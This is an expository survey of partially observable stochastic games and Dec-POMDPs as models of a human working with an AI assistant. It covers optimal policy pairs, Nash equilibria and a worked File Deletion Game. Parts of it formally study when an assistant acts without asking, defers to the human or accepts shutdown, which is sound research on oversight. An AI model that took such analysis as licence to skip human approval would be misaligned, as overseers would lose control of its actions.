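# Partially observable stochastic games as a model of human-AI interaction: optimal policy pairs and why they are hard to characterise

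## Two decision-makers, hidden information and one payoff

A partially observable stochastic game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who act step by step in a world that changes with their actions and that none of them sees completely. Each player receives private, possibly noisy observations and must choose its actions based only on these. If all players also receive the same reward, the game has a common payoff, and researchers in automated planning call it a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a dictionary between game theory and reinforcement learning, lists this equivalence as true by definition, so it needs no proof.

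Economists and control engineers studied the common-payoff case long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence, because it describes a team of people or machines that share a goal but have different information. Over the past decade, AI safety researchers have applied it to a team of two, a human and an AI system that works for her. A common payoff rules out any conflict of interest between them, so every failure in such a game happens because one player knows something the other does not, or because the two fail to coordinate.

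### One decision-maker

The simplest precursor of the model is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which a single agent always knows the current state. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$ for the next state $s'$ given the present state $s$ and action $a$, and a reward $R$ for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action but on nothing earlier. The agent aims to maximise the expected sum of rewards. The process either stops after a fixed number of steps, called its horizon, or runs for ever with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1 to keep the sum finite. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state (and, with a fixed horizon, for each time).

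Garrido-Merchán's example is a corridor with three cells: left, middle and right. A step succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. Entering the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1, after which there is nothing more to earn, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Let $V(M)$ stand for the expected discounted reward of an agent that starts in the middle and keeps walking right. With probability 0.8 it collects its reward at once, and with probability 0.2 it faces the same problem one step later, so

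$$V(M) = 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.9 \times V(M), \qquad V(M) = 0.8/0.82 \approx 0.976.$$

The left cell's value follows from the middle cell's by the same reasoning and is about 0.857. MDPs take little computation to solve because each cell's value can be calculated from only its own number and its neighbour's.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent receives an observation $o$ instead of seeing the state. The probability of this observation, $O(o \mid s', a)$, depends on the state $s'$ the agent has just reached and the action $a$ that took it there. One observation may fit many states, so the policy has to depend on the whole history of what the agent has observed and done. Histories lengthen with every step, so a table with an entry for each possible history soon becomes enormous.

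The way out is the belief state, a probability distribution $b$ over the hidden states. When the agent takes action $a$ and then observes $o$, it replaces $b$ by

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}.$$

The sum applies the transition table to the old belief. The factor in front of it reweights each state by how likely the observation was given that state, and the denominator, the overall probability of observing $o$, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this is simply Bayes' rule. They credit Åström with proving in 1965 that the belief state is a sufficient statistic, which means an agent can choose its actions as well from its belief alone as from its full history.

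Suppose an object is equally likely to be in either of two rooms, and a sensor identifies the correct room 85% of the time. Garrido-Merchán calculates that after one reading of "left", the belief that the object is in the left room is 0.85, and after a second it is $0.85^2/(0.85^2 + 0.15^2) \approx 0.970$. If the second reading had been "right", the belief would have returned to 0.5, and the agent could have acted as if it had taken no readings, even though its history would contain two. A POMDP therefore becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs. But even two rooms give a continuum of possible beliefs, so methods that go through the states one by one no longer apply directly.

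### A second player

Now let a second decision-maker into the same world, with her own actions and her own view of it. Writing $H$ for the human and $A$ for the AI system, the two-player common-payoff game is the tuple

$$G = \langle\, \mathcal{S},\ \mathcal{A}^H, \mathcal{A}^A,\ T,\ \Omega^H, \Omega^A,\ O,\ R,\ P_0,\ \gamma \,\rangle.$$

Its parts are these:

- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states the world can be in.
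- $\mathcal{A}^H$ and $\mathcal{A}^A$ are the actions open to the human and to the AI.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^A)$ is the probability that the world moves from $s$ to $s'$ when the two take actions $a^H$ and $a^A$. Neither player controls the world alone.
- $\Omega^H$ and $\Omega^A$ are the observations each player can receive.
- $O(o^H, o^A \mid s', a^H, a^A)$ is the probability that the human observes $o^H$ and the AI observes $o^A$ once the world has reached $s'$. It is one joint distribution, because the same disturbance may blur both views at once.
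- $R(s, a^H, a^A)$ is the reward, a single number that counts for both.
- $P_0$ is the probability distribution from which the first state comes.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor; a game with a last step has a horizon in its place or beside it.

Play starts in a state drawn at random from $P_0$. At each step, the players choose their actions simultaneously, each using only its own record. The pair then earns the reward, the state changes, and each player receives its next observation. Some definitions, such as the one in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026), also include an observation before the first action by making $P_0$ a joint distribution over states and observations.

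A policy $\pi^H$ for the human maps everything she has observed and done so far to her next action, or to probabilities over her next actions, and $\pi^A$ does the same for the AI. A pair of policies has one value,

$$J(\pi^H, \pi^A) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^A_t)\Big],$$

the expected discounted sum of rewards when the two play according to it. An optimal policy pair is one whose value no other pair exceeds.

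Garrido-Merchán's one-step problem with two rescuers is a minimal example that includes every part of the tuple. A victim is behind the left or the right door with equal probability. Each rescuer receives a private signal that indicates the correct door with probability 0.8, then enters a door. They score 10 if both enter the correct door and −10 if both enter the wrong one, and they receive a penalty if they split up. There are two states, and each player has two actions and two observations. The observation function consists of eight probabilities, one for each combination of a state and a pair of signals.

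If the rescuers could compare signals and both were "left", the victim would be on the left with probability $0.8^2/(0.8^2+0.2^2) \approx 0.941$. But neither sees the other's signal, so a rescuer whose own signal is "left" gives the left door a probability of only 0.8. She also has to predict what her partner will do, and for that she needs the probability that his signal was "left" too, which is $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. Her belief must therefore cover everything her partner has seen as well as the victim's position.

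Other well-known models come out of the same tuple when the number of players, their view of the state or the reward changes:

| Model | Decision-makers | View of the state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | one | complete | one |
| POMDP | one | partial | one |
| Multi-agent MDP | several | complete for each | common |
| Decentralised MDP (Dec-MDP) | several | complete only if they pool their observations | common |
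| Dec-POMDP | several | partial, perhaps even when pooled | common |
| Stochastic game, or Markov game | several | complete for each | one per player |
| Partially observable stochastic game | several | partial | one per player |

The rescuers' problem belongs in the Dec-POMDP row because even their pooled signals leave some doubt about the door. With perfect sensors, it would belong in one of the simpler rows above.

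### Teams, controllers and planners

The common-payoff case began in economics. Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, wanted to analyse organisations scientifically, but he thought the whole task too big and started with the simplest kind, which he called a team. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different variables and act on possibly different information. This places team theory between single-person decision theory under uncertainty and game theory. Much of the early mathematics is in a discussion paper by Radner and Marschak (1955), *Team Decision Problems*, which the *Annals of Mathematical Statistics* published in 1962.

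Those first team problems were already hard, even though each member decides only once. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes the two landmark results. Radner found that if all the random quantities are Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, some optimal policies are linear functions of what each member observes. Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard, a term explained below.

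Control engineers extended the problem to decisions made in sequence. Sinha and colleagues trace this work, known as decentralised stochastic control, to Witsenhausen's papers of the early 1970s. An early action can change what a later decision-maker sees, and control theorists classify problems by what the later decision-maker knows when this happens. Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues define a team's information structure as partially nested if, whenever one member's action affects what a second member knows, the second also has access to the information on which the first acted. They call the structure nonclassical if this condition fails. A human with an AI assistant will often be in the nonclassical case, because the assistant changes what the human sees using information that the human does not have.

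The name Dec-POMDP comes from artificial intelligence. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013), first presented in 2000, was written with cases in mind such as two robots pushing a box together. The robots could tell each other everything they sense, but talking takes time that they could spend pushing, so a planner has to decide what each robot should do between messages based on that robot's own sensors. Peshkin and colleagues used essentially the same model in 2000 and called it a partially observable identical payoff stochastic game.

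How much harder does planning become when the information is split between two heads? Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman answered in terms of complexity classes, which sort yes-or-no questions by the time or memory that an algorithm needs to answer them. The question here is whether any joint policy earns a total reward of at least some number $K$. Four classes matter:

- P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input.
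- NP contains the questions for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly, even if finding one may take far longer.
- PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- NEXP, short for nondeterministic exponential time, contains the questions for which a proposed solution may be exponentially long and an algorithm can check it in exponential time.

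Each class contains the ones above it, and P is provably smaller than NEXP. A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. When the horizon is shorter than the number of states, solving MDPs is complete for P, solving POMDPs is complete for PSPACE, and solving Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents is complete for NEXP.

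Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, then gave the first exact dynamic programming algorithm for the general game, in which each player $i$ has its own reward function $R_i$. A symposium version by Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004) tried the method on a cooperative case. Two nodes share a broadcast channel, and their messages collide if both transmit at once. Each node gets only a noisy signal of whether a message went through, and the pair earns a reward of 1 for every message that does. As in the rescuers' problem, the players share no single belief state from which a planner could work backwards, so the algorithm had to do without one.

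### A human and an AI as the two players

The players in the tuple can be a person and a piece of software as well as robots or network nodes. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) models software assistants as partially observable stochastic games. In one example, a user wants to move a mouse cursor to one of several targets along a line. Her actions are a move to the left or right, −1 or +1, and she slips with some small probability. The assistant's action is the gain, which sets how far the cursor travels for each movement of her hand, so the new position is the old one plus the product of the two actions. Each round adds a penalty of 1. Both players see the cursor and the targets, but only the user knows which target she wants, so the assistant keeps a belief over the targets and updates it after each of her moves. An email client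 that sorts an inbox has the same structure, since it has to infer from its user's actions whether she cares more about urgent work or about messages from friends.

People and software usually take turns, whereas the players in the tuple move at the same time. The tuple can still represent turn-taking if the waiting player has only one available action, which does nothing. Gori and colleagues use such idle moves to show that their turn-by-turn model is equivalent to a partially observable stochastic game.

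The second and more important choice in the cursor example is that the user follows a fixed rule, heading for her target and occasionally slipping. Because her policy is fixed, she can be treated as part of the environment, which leaves the assistant as the only decision-maker, facing a POMDP. Fern and colleagues modelled assistance in this way in 2014, with the user's goal as the hidden part of the state. This simplification makes the problem far easier to solve, and it holds as long as the user does not react to the assistant. If she changes her habits in response to it, the transition probabilities it has learned become out of date. A user with a fixed rule also cannot act purely to make her goal clear.

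*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the human a full player because of that second limitation. The paper builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from someone's behaviour the reward function that would make that behaviour optimal. Applied naively, this technique has two flaws. A robot that copies the reward function of a person who wants coffee in the morning will try to get coffee for itself, when it should get coffee for the person. The technique also assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A good teacher slows down, explains, and shows the pupil where the spare supplies are.

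A cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game solves both problems. It begins with a random draw of a world state and a parameter $\theta$, which determines the reward function $R(s, a^H, a^A; \theta)$. The human sees $\theta$. The robot does not, though both know the distribution it came from. At every step, both see the current state and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward. The robot's policy takes only states and actions as input, so the robot cannot learn $\theta$ from its own rewards and has to learn it from what the human does. Because the robot's mistakes also lower the human's reward, she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without a separate reward for either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the employer and employee of economic theory. The employee has desires of his own that the contract must counter, while in their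 game the whole problem comes from the difference in what the human and the robot know.

Games of this kind are now called assistance games. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes one as a two-player game in which a user and an assistant act in a shared environment and share a reward function that the assistant is initially uncertain about. The cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game is the version in which the human's goal is the only hidden information. Shah and colleagues' 2020 definition also allowed the state of the world to be hidden, but they did not study the consequences.

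*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) adds a set $\Theta$ of possible goal parameters to the tuple $G$ and makes the reward depend on the true parameter, which only the human observes. Either player may receive private information at any time, and either may act on the world in ways that alter what the other sees. The assistant may therefore know things about the world that the human does not, such as what is in a file she has never opened. Games that model when an assistant accepts shutdown belong to the same family.

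This tuple has no separate element for communication. If the players can talk, their messages are actions for the sender and observations for the receiver. To compare games with and without communication, Emmons and colleagues add a channel in this way, large enough for the sender to convey all its private information.

The parameter $\theta$ looks like a new ingredient, but formally it is one more private observation. To see this, fold it into the state. Let the enlarged state be the pair $\tilde{s} = (s, \theta)$, and let the transitions change $s$ as before while leaving $\theta$ alone:

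$$\tilde{T}\big((s', \theta') \mid (s, \theta), a^H, a^A\big) = \begin{cases} T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^A) & \text{if } \theta' = \theta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If we define the reward as $\tilde{R}(\tilde{s}, a^H, a^A) = R(s, a^H, a^A; \theta)$, add $\theta$ to what the human observes from the start, and leave the AI's observations unchanged, we get an ordinary Dec-POMDP. Both the human and the AI know the function $\tilde{R}$, but the AI does not know the value of $\theta$, in the same sense that a rescuer does not know her partner's signal. Garrido-Merchán notes that turning an unknown parameter into a hidden state is the same construction Harsanyi used in game theory, when he treated a player's unknown preferences as a "type" that chance assigns before play begins.

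Every general fact about Dec-POMDPs therefore applies to assistance games, and uncertainty about what a person wants needs no separate mathematics. Some recent work models uncertainty about the person's goal and uncertainty about the world in the same way. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, the human observes a hidden state of the world and the assistant observes only her actions. The state may represent her goal or anything else that affects the reward. A goal parameter is still an unusually convenient kind of hidden information, because it never changes and the human sees all of it from the start.

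### Assumptions

The standard analysis of these games rests on four assumptions.

1. **Common payoff.** The human and the AI receive the same reward at every step, and the AI has no other aim. Gori and colleagues keep separate reward functions in their model, so that an assistant can, for instance, look further ahead than its user does.
2. **Common prior.** Before anyone observes anything, both players assign the same probabilities to the possible states and to the possible goals of the human.
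3. **Common knowledge of the game.** Both players know every part of the tuple, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.
4. **Perfect memory.** Each player can base its next action on everything it has observed and done so far. Sinha and colleagues study the alternative, in which a player carries only a fixed number of memory states from one step to the next.

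## What an optimal policy pair is, and how it differs from an equilibrium

An optimal policy pair maximises the expected common payoff $J$:

$$(\pi^{H*}, \pi^{A*}) \in \arg\max_{\pi^H,\ \pi^A} J(\pi^H, \pi^A),$$

where the maximum runs over both policies at once. The right-hand side is a set because several pairs may tie for first place. The definition suits a designer who writes instructions for both players before the game starts, when nobody has observed anything. *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* represents a team with shared beliefs and preferences as a single rational individual with imperfect recall. This individual makes the decisions of both players, but while making one player's decisions cannot remember what the other has seen.

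A player inside the game controls only half of the pair. If the AI's policy is fixed, the human can do no better than a best response to it, which is a policy satisfying

$$\pi^H \in \arg\max_{\hat\pi^H} J(\hat\pi^H, \pi^A).$$

The AI's best responses to her policy have the same form. A Nash equilibrium is a pair in which each policy is a best response to the other. Team theorists call such a pair person-by-person optimal, and call a pair team-optimal only if it is the best overall. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (Sanjari and Yüksel, 2018) defines both terms for teams of any size, where the team minimises a cost instead of maximising a payoff.

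Every optimal pair is a Nash equilibrium, as Emmons and colleagues note. If the human could raise the payoff by changing only her own policy, the pair would not be optimal. The same is true for the AI. This argument works only because the human and the AI share a payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the outcome with the highest total payoff is not an equilibrium, because each prisoner gains by betraying the other.

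An equilibrium need not be optimal, even when both players have the same payoff. At an equilibrium, neither player can raise the payoff by changing only their own policy, but changing both policies together might raise it.

### The File Deletion Game

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. In this one-round assistance game, each player has private observations, and the assistant can take a proposed action, wait for the human's approval (defer), or shut itself off.

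In the example, a human wants to delete some files with the assistant's help. Her operating system is version 1.0 or version 2.0 with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Each of the four combinations therefore has probability 1/4. Running the code earns the pair the following payoffs:

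| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Compatible code has a higher payoff on version 2.0 because that version runs faster. Modern code crashes a version 1.0 computer, while legacy code on version 2.0 fails without doing much harm. If the code does not run, the payoff is 0, no matter who stopped it. Code that runs has the same payoff whether or not the assistant asked for approval first.

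The assistant has three options for each type of code, so it has nine deterministic policies. The human needs a rule only for when the assistant waits. She can approve or refuse on each version, which gives her four policies, so there are 36 pairs in all.

There is no need to evaluate the 36 pairs one by one. For each of the human's policies, the assistant's best reply can be worked out separately for legacy and modern code. If the assistant runs legacy code without asking, this adds $(3-1)/4 = 1/2$ to the expected payoff. Running modern code without asking adds $(-5+5)/4 = 0$, and stopping adds 0. Only the value of waiting depends on what the human would do:

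| Human approves on | Waiting on legacy adds | Waiting on modern adds | Assistant's best reply | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither version | 0 | 0 | run legacy; any choice on modern | 1/2 |
| 1.0 only | 3/4 | −5/4 | wait on legacy; run or stop on modern | 3/4 |
| 2.0 only | −1/4 | 5/4 | run legacy; wait on modern | 7/4 |
| both versions | 1/2 | 0 | run or wait on legacy; any choice on modern | 1/2 |

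The optimal payoff is 7/4. To achieve it, the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks about modern code, and the human approves only on version 2.0. With legacy code, they lose 1 if the version is 2.0 and gain 3 if it is 1.0, but the assistant cannot tell these cases apart. Garber and colleagues report that this policy pair is the unique optimum, and that the two players can earn at most 1 if the assistant always waits. The remaining payoffs and the equilibria are computed from their published table.

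### Why an optimal pair exists and need not randomise

The search through 36 pairs left out policies that randomise. To see that this was harmless, take any pair in which the players randomise independently, and hold the human's policy fixed. Let $Q(o, a)$ be the expected payoff if the assistant observes $o$ and takes action $a$. Its randomised policy then earns, after observing $o$,

$$\sum_{a} \pi^A(a \mid o)\, Q(o, a) \ \le\ \max_a Q(o, a),$$

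because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The assistant therefore loses nothing if it always takes one of the actions with the highest $Q$. Making this change for every observation turns its policy into a deterministic one. The human's policy can then be replaced in the same way, with the assistant's new policy held fixed.

For every randomised pair there is a deterministic pair that does at least as well. A game with finitely many observations and actions has finitely many deterministic pairs, so one of them has the highest payoff. That pair is optimal even when randomised pairs are allowed.

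The appendix by Garber and colleagues uses the same replacement, one player at a time, and adds that if only one deterministic pair is optimal, no randomised pair is optimal. An optimal policy can randomise only between actions that tie for best, and always choosing any one of these actions would also be optimal, so there would be more than one optimal deterministic pair. The optimal pair in the File Deletion Game is therefore unique even when the players may randomise.

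*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) proves that some deterministic pair is optimal in games with many steps. The proof treats each complete policy as a single move in a one-shot game. It uses Kuhn's 1953 theorem that a player with perfect memory who randomises at every step could get the same results by drawing one complete deterministic policy at random before the game begins. The value of a randomised pair is therefore an average of the values of deterministic pairs, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

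Independent randomisation is of no use, then, but perhaps the players could gain by randomising together. Suppose both see the result $z$ of a coin toss that has nothing to do with the state, and play the pair $(\pi^H_z, \pi^A_z)$. Their expected payoff is

$$\sum_z P(z)\, J(\pi^H_z, \pi^A_z) \ \le\ \max_{\pi^H,\ \pi^A} J(\pi^H, \pi^A),$$

which is once again an average. In the File Deletion Game, a fair coin that switches the players between a pair worth 7/4 and a pair worth 3/4 earns them 5/4. The coin has to be unrelated to the state for this result to hold. A shared signal that carried news of the version or the code would be an extra observation, and that could raise the optimum.

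Finiteness matters too, because a game with infinitely many actions may have no optimal pair. Suppose the AI sees a random bit and chooses any real number $x$, which reduces the shared payoff by $x^2$. The human sees $x$ and guesses the bit, and a correct guess adds 1 to the payoff. If the AI chooses 0 for one value of the bit and $\varepsilon > 0$ for the other, the human can always guess correctly, and the expected payoff is $1 - \varepsilon^2/2$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a higher payoff, but at $\varepsilon = 0$ the number no longer reveals the bit, and she is right only half the time. The expected payoff can get arbitrarily close to 1 but never reach it, so no optimal pair exists. *On the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues, 2015) discusses control problems that lack an optimum in the same way, even if the players may randomise, and gives conditions that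 guarantee one.

### Equilibria that are not optimal

Suppose the human and the assistant in the File Deletion Game settle on a different arrangement. The assistant asks about legacy code and stops when the code is modern, and the human approves only on version 1.0. This earns 3/4. The human has no reason to change, because every question she gets is about legacy code, which is good on version 1.0 and bad on version 2.0. The assistant has no reason to change either. If it asked about modern code, she would approve it exactly when it crashes her computer, and running it without asking is worth 0 on average.

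The following payoffs show what happens if one or both of them switch to the optimal pair:

| | Human approves on 1.0 only | Human approves on 2.0 only |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant waits on legacy, stops on modern | 3/4 | −1/4 |
| Assistant runs legacy, waits on modern | −3/4 | 7/4 |

Whoever switches alone makes things worse for both. They can reach 7/4 only by switching together.

This equilibrium withstands more changes than the definition requires. A pair of policies in this game consists of four decisions: the assistant's choice for each type of code and the human's choice for each version. Changing any two of them, even one from each player, also fails to raise the payoff above 3/4. Changing three can raise it to 1, and changing all four gives the optimum. Some solution concepts allow for such joint changes. *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis* extends stable solutions from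 single decisions to sets of decisions, and *Team Theory and Person-by-Person Optimization with Binary Decisions* (2012) lets groups of $m$ decision-makers revise their choices together. In a team of two, jointly revising both complete policies is the same as searching for the optimal pair.

Some equilibria are even worse. Suppose the assistant runs legacy code, stops on modern code and never asks, while the human would approve anything. This policy pair earns 1/2. The human cannot raise that by changing her policy, because the assistant never asks her. The assistant gains nothing by asking about modern code, because she would approve on both versions and the average payoff would be 0.

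Seven of the 36 deterministic pairs are Nash equilibria. One earns 7/4, two earn 3/4 and four earn 1/2. No equilibrium, randomised or not, earns less than 1/2, because the assistant can guarantee that much, whatever the human does, by running legacy code and stopping on modern code. The optimal payoff is therefore 3.5 times that of the worst equilibrium, a ratio game theorists call the price of anarchy.

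Poor equilibria matter in practice because a common way to search for a good pair, improving one policy at a time, can end at one. The search finds a best response for the human, then one for the AI, and so on until neither policy changes. At each step the partner's policy is fixed, so the player faces a POMDP. *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014) formulates this POMDP as a linear program, a type of optimisation problem with efficient general solution methods. The payoff never falls from one step to the next. If a player switches only for a real gain, the search must end, because there are finitely many deterministic pairs, and the pair it ends at is a Nash equilibrium.

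Which equilibrium the search reaches depends on where it starts. If the assistant in the File Deletion Game begins by always waiting, the human's best response is to approve only on version 2.0, which gives a payoff of 1. The assistant then does better to run legacy code without asking, which raises the payoff to 7/4. But if the human begins by approving only on version 1.0, the assistant responds by waiting on legacy code and can do no better than stop on modern code, and the search ends with a payoff of 3/4.

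If the human begins by refusing everything, the outcome depends on how the assistant breaks a tie, because running, waiting and stopping are all worth 0 on modern code. If the assistant waits, the human discovers that approving on version 2.0 raises the payoff, and the pair reaches the optimum. If it stops, she never gets a question, and the pair's expected payoff stays at 1/2.

*On the Optimality of Implicit Feedback in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proposes this kind of alternating search for a transmitter and a receiver. The search is sub-optimal but takes less computation than optimising both policies together. The paper also suggests that restricting the pair to policies that do not change over time may remove some of the low-reward equilibria.

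### When every equilibrium is optimal

Radner found a class of team problems in which the search cannot get stuck. In these problems each player acts once, neither player's action affects what the other observes, and each action is a number rather than a choice among a few options. Radner also requires the payoff in every state to be a concave and differentiable function of the two actions taken together. A function is concave if its value at the midpoint between any two points is at least the average of its values at those points. Its graph can have a flat top but not two peaks with a valley between them.

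At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by a small change to its own action, so the slope of the payoff is zero in each player's direction, provided that neither action is at the edge of its permitted range. Because the payoff is differentiable, its slope is then also zero in every direction that combines changes by both players. A concave function has zero slope in every direction only at a maximum, so the equilibrium is optimal. The same reasoning applies to whole policies, because the expected payoff is an average of concave functions and is therefore concave.

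The full theorem, set out by Sanjari and Yüksel, also requires that the best achievable expected payoff be finite and that the expected payoff remain finite when the policies change slightly. The second requirement fails in some applications, and Krainak and colleagues later found weaker conditions that can replace it. *When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) proves a related result for actions chosen from bounded convex sets, where an action may lie at the edge of its range. If all members have the same convex and continuously differentiable cost function, every equilibrium is team-optimal.

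As an illustration, suppose a human and an AI turn the same dial by amounts $x$ and $y$. They want the total to match an unknown target $s$, but large adjustments are costly, so the payoff is

$$-(x + y - s)^2 - x^2 - y^2.$$

The target follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each player gets a reading, $o^H$ or $o^A$, equal to the target plus independent normal noise of variance 1. Setting the slope in the human's direction to zero gives

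$$2x = \mathbb{E}[s \mid o^H] - \mathbb{E}[y \mid o^H].$$

One candidate is a pair of policies in which each player moves the dial by a fixed multiple $k$ of its own reading. The human's best estimate of both the target and the AI's reading is half her own reading. Her equation then becomes $2k = 1/2 - k/2$, so $k = 1/5$. By symmetry, the AI's equation gives the same answer. This calculation shows only that the two policies are best responses to each other. By Radner's theorem, no other pair does better, including pairs with nonlinear rules.

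Concavity alone does not guarantee that an equilibrium is optimal. Suppose each player chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and their shared payoff is the smaller of the two efforts. This function is concave, but it is not differentiable where the efforts are equal. If both players choose 0, neither can raise the payoff alone, so this is an equilibrium, although they would earn 1 if both chose 1.

The File Deletion Game falls outside the theorem because the players choose from a short list. Randomising does not bring it inside, even though probabilities vary continuously. The expected payoff then contains products of the human's probabilities and the assistant's, and these products make it non-concave. Suppose the players start at the equilibrium worth 3/4 and each independently follows the optimal policy with probability $t$. The four payoffs from the switching table give an expected payoff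 of

$$\tfrac{3}{4}(1-t)^2 - t(1-t) + \tfrac{7}{4}t^2 = \tfrac{3}{4} - \tfrac{5}{2}t + \tfrac{7}{2}t^2.$$

It falls to about 0.30 at $t \approx 0.36$ before rising to 7/4, so a valley separates the two equilibria.

Concavity can also fail when one player's action changes what the other sees. Witsenhausen's counterexample has a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, like the dial, but the second player's noisy observation depends on the first player's action. Gupta and colleagues explain that once the second player responds optimally, the expected cost is no longer convex in the first player's policy. An optimal solution exists, but it is not linear. Yüksel and Saldi note more generally that convexity is natural for a single decision-maker who observes everything, but does not extend to a large class of team problems. An AI that works for a human usually affects what she sees, so Radner's theorem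 will often not apply to it.

### Other solution concepts

Game theorists have other definitions of a solution, and some of them exclude poor equilibria. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player leads by committing to a policy, and the other learns what the policy is and plays a best response. With a common payoff, a leader who anticipates this response solves

$$\max_{\pi^H} \Big[ \max_{\pi^A} J(\pi^H, \pi^A) \Big] = \max_{\pi^H,\ \pi^A} J(\pi^H, \pi^A),$$

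so the result is an optimal pair, and it would be equally good if the AI led. The table of the human's four policies and the assistant's best replies is a calculation of this kind, with the human as leader. The follower has to know the leader's whole policy and not just the action it produces. The equivalence also depends on the common prior. If the human and the AI assign different probabilities to the states, they are no longer maximising the same expected payoff, and it starts to matter who leads.

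In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of policies at random from a known distribution and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is an equilibrium if neither player can gain by deviating from its instructions. When players' interests conflict, a mediator can sometimes help them reach a better total than any Nash equilibrium offers. As with a shared coin, it cannot do so here, because the result is an average over policy pairs and cannot exceed the best pair's result. Correlated equilibria can also be poor solutions, since they include every Nash equilibrium, in which case the mediator always gives the same instructions, and any lottery over Nash equilibria whose outcome both players observe.

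In games where players move in turn, perfect Bayesian equilibrium requires more than Nash equilibrium. Each player must also have a sensible plan for situations that never arise in equilibrium, based on some belief about how they came about. For example, in the earlier equilibria, the assistant runs legacy code, stops on modern code and never asks. If it did ask, the human would have to assign some probability $p$ to the code being legacy. On version 1.0, approving is worth $3p - 5(1-p)$, which is at least 0 if $p \ge 5/8$. On version 2.0, it is worth $-p + 5(1-p)$, which is at least 0 if $p \le 5/6$. The assistant does not know the version, so an unexpected question should lead to the same $p$ on both.

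Any $p$ between 5/8 and 5/6 therefore justifies a human who would approve everything, and the equilibrium worth 1/2 survives. A human who would refuse everything needs $p$ to be both at most 5/8 and at least 5/6, which is impossible. This rules out two of the seven deterministic equilibria but leaves both worth 3/4 and two worth 1/2. Garber and colleagues suggest perfect Bayesian equilibrium for future work on cases where the players have different priors or the human is irrational. They study optimal pairs and best responses because the results then apply to any learning algorithm that finds them, though they warn that an algorithm that fails to find them may behave differently.

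They also consider a human who does not reason about the assistant's policy. She approves if running the code has a positive expected payoff given her own observation, and draws no conclusion from the assistant's decision to ask. The assistant then plays a best response to her rule. In the File Deletion Game, running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so she approves only on version 2.0, and the pair reaches the optimum of 7/4 without any planning by her. This result depends on the payoffs. If modern code on version 2.0 earned 0.5 instead of 5, she would refuse on both versions and the pair would earn 1/2, while the optimal pair would earn 3/4.

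## Why each policy must depend on private observations

The optimal policy pair in the File Deletion Game uses both the assistant's view of the code and the human's knowledge of her version. If both players ignore what they see, they can either run the code every time, for an average payoff of $(3-5-1+5)/4 = 1/2$, or never run it. The table compares this with the best payoff when they use more of their observations.

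| Observations in use | Best rule | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Run all code | 1/2 |
| Only the assistant's | Run legacy code; either choice on modern | 1/2 |
| Only the human's | Run code on version 2.0 only | 1 |
| Both, without talking | Assistant runs legacy and asks about modern; human approves on 2.0 | 7/4 |
| Both, pooled | Run compatible code only | 2 |

The assistant's observation is worth nothing without the human's. Legacy code earns 1 on average and modern code earns 0, so knowing the type gives the assistant no reason to stop in either case. When combined with the human's observation, the assistant's raises the payoff from 1 to 7/4, a gain of 3/4. The human's observation is worth 1/2 alone and 5/4 when combined with the assistant's. The value of an observation in a team therefore depends on what the partner sees and does.

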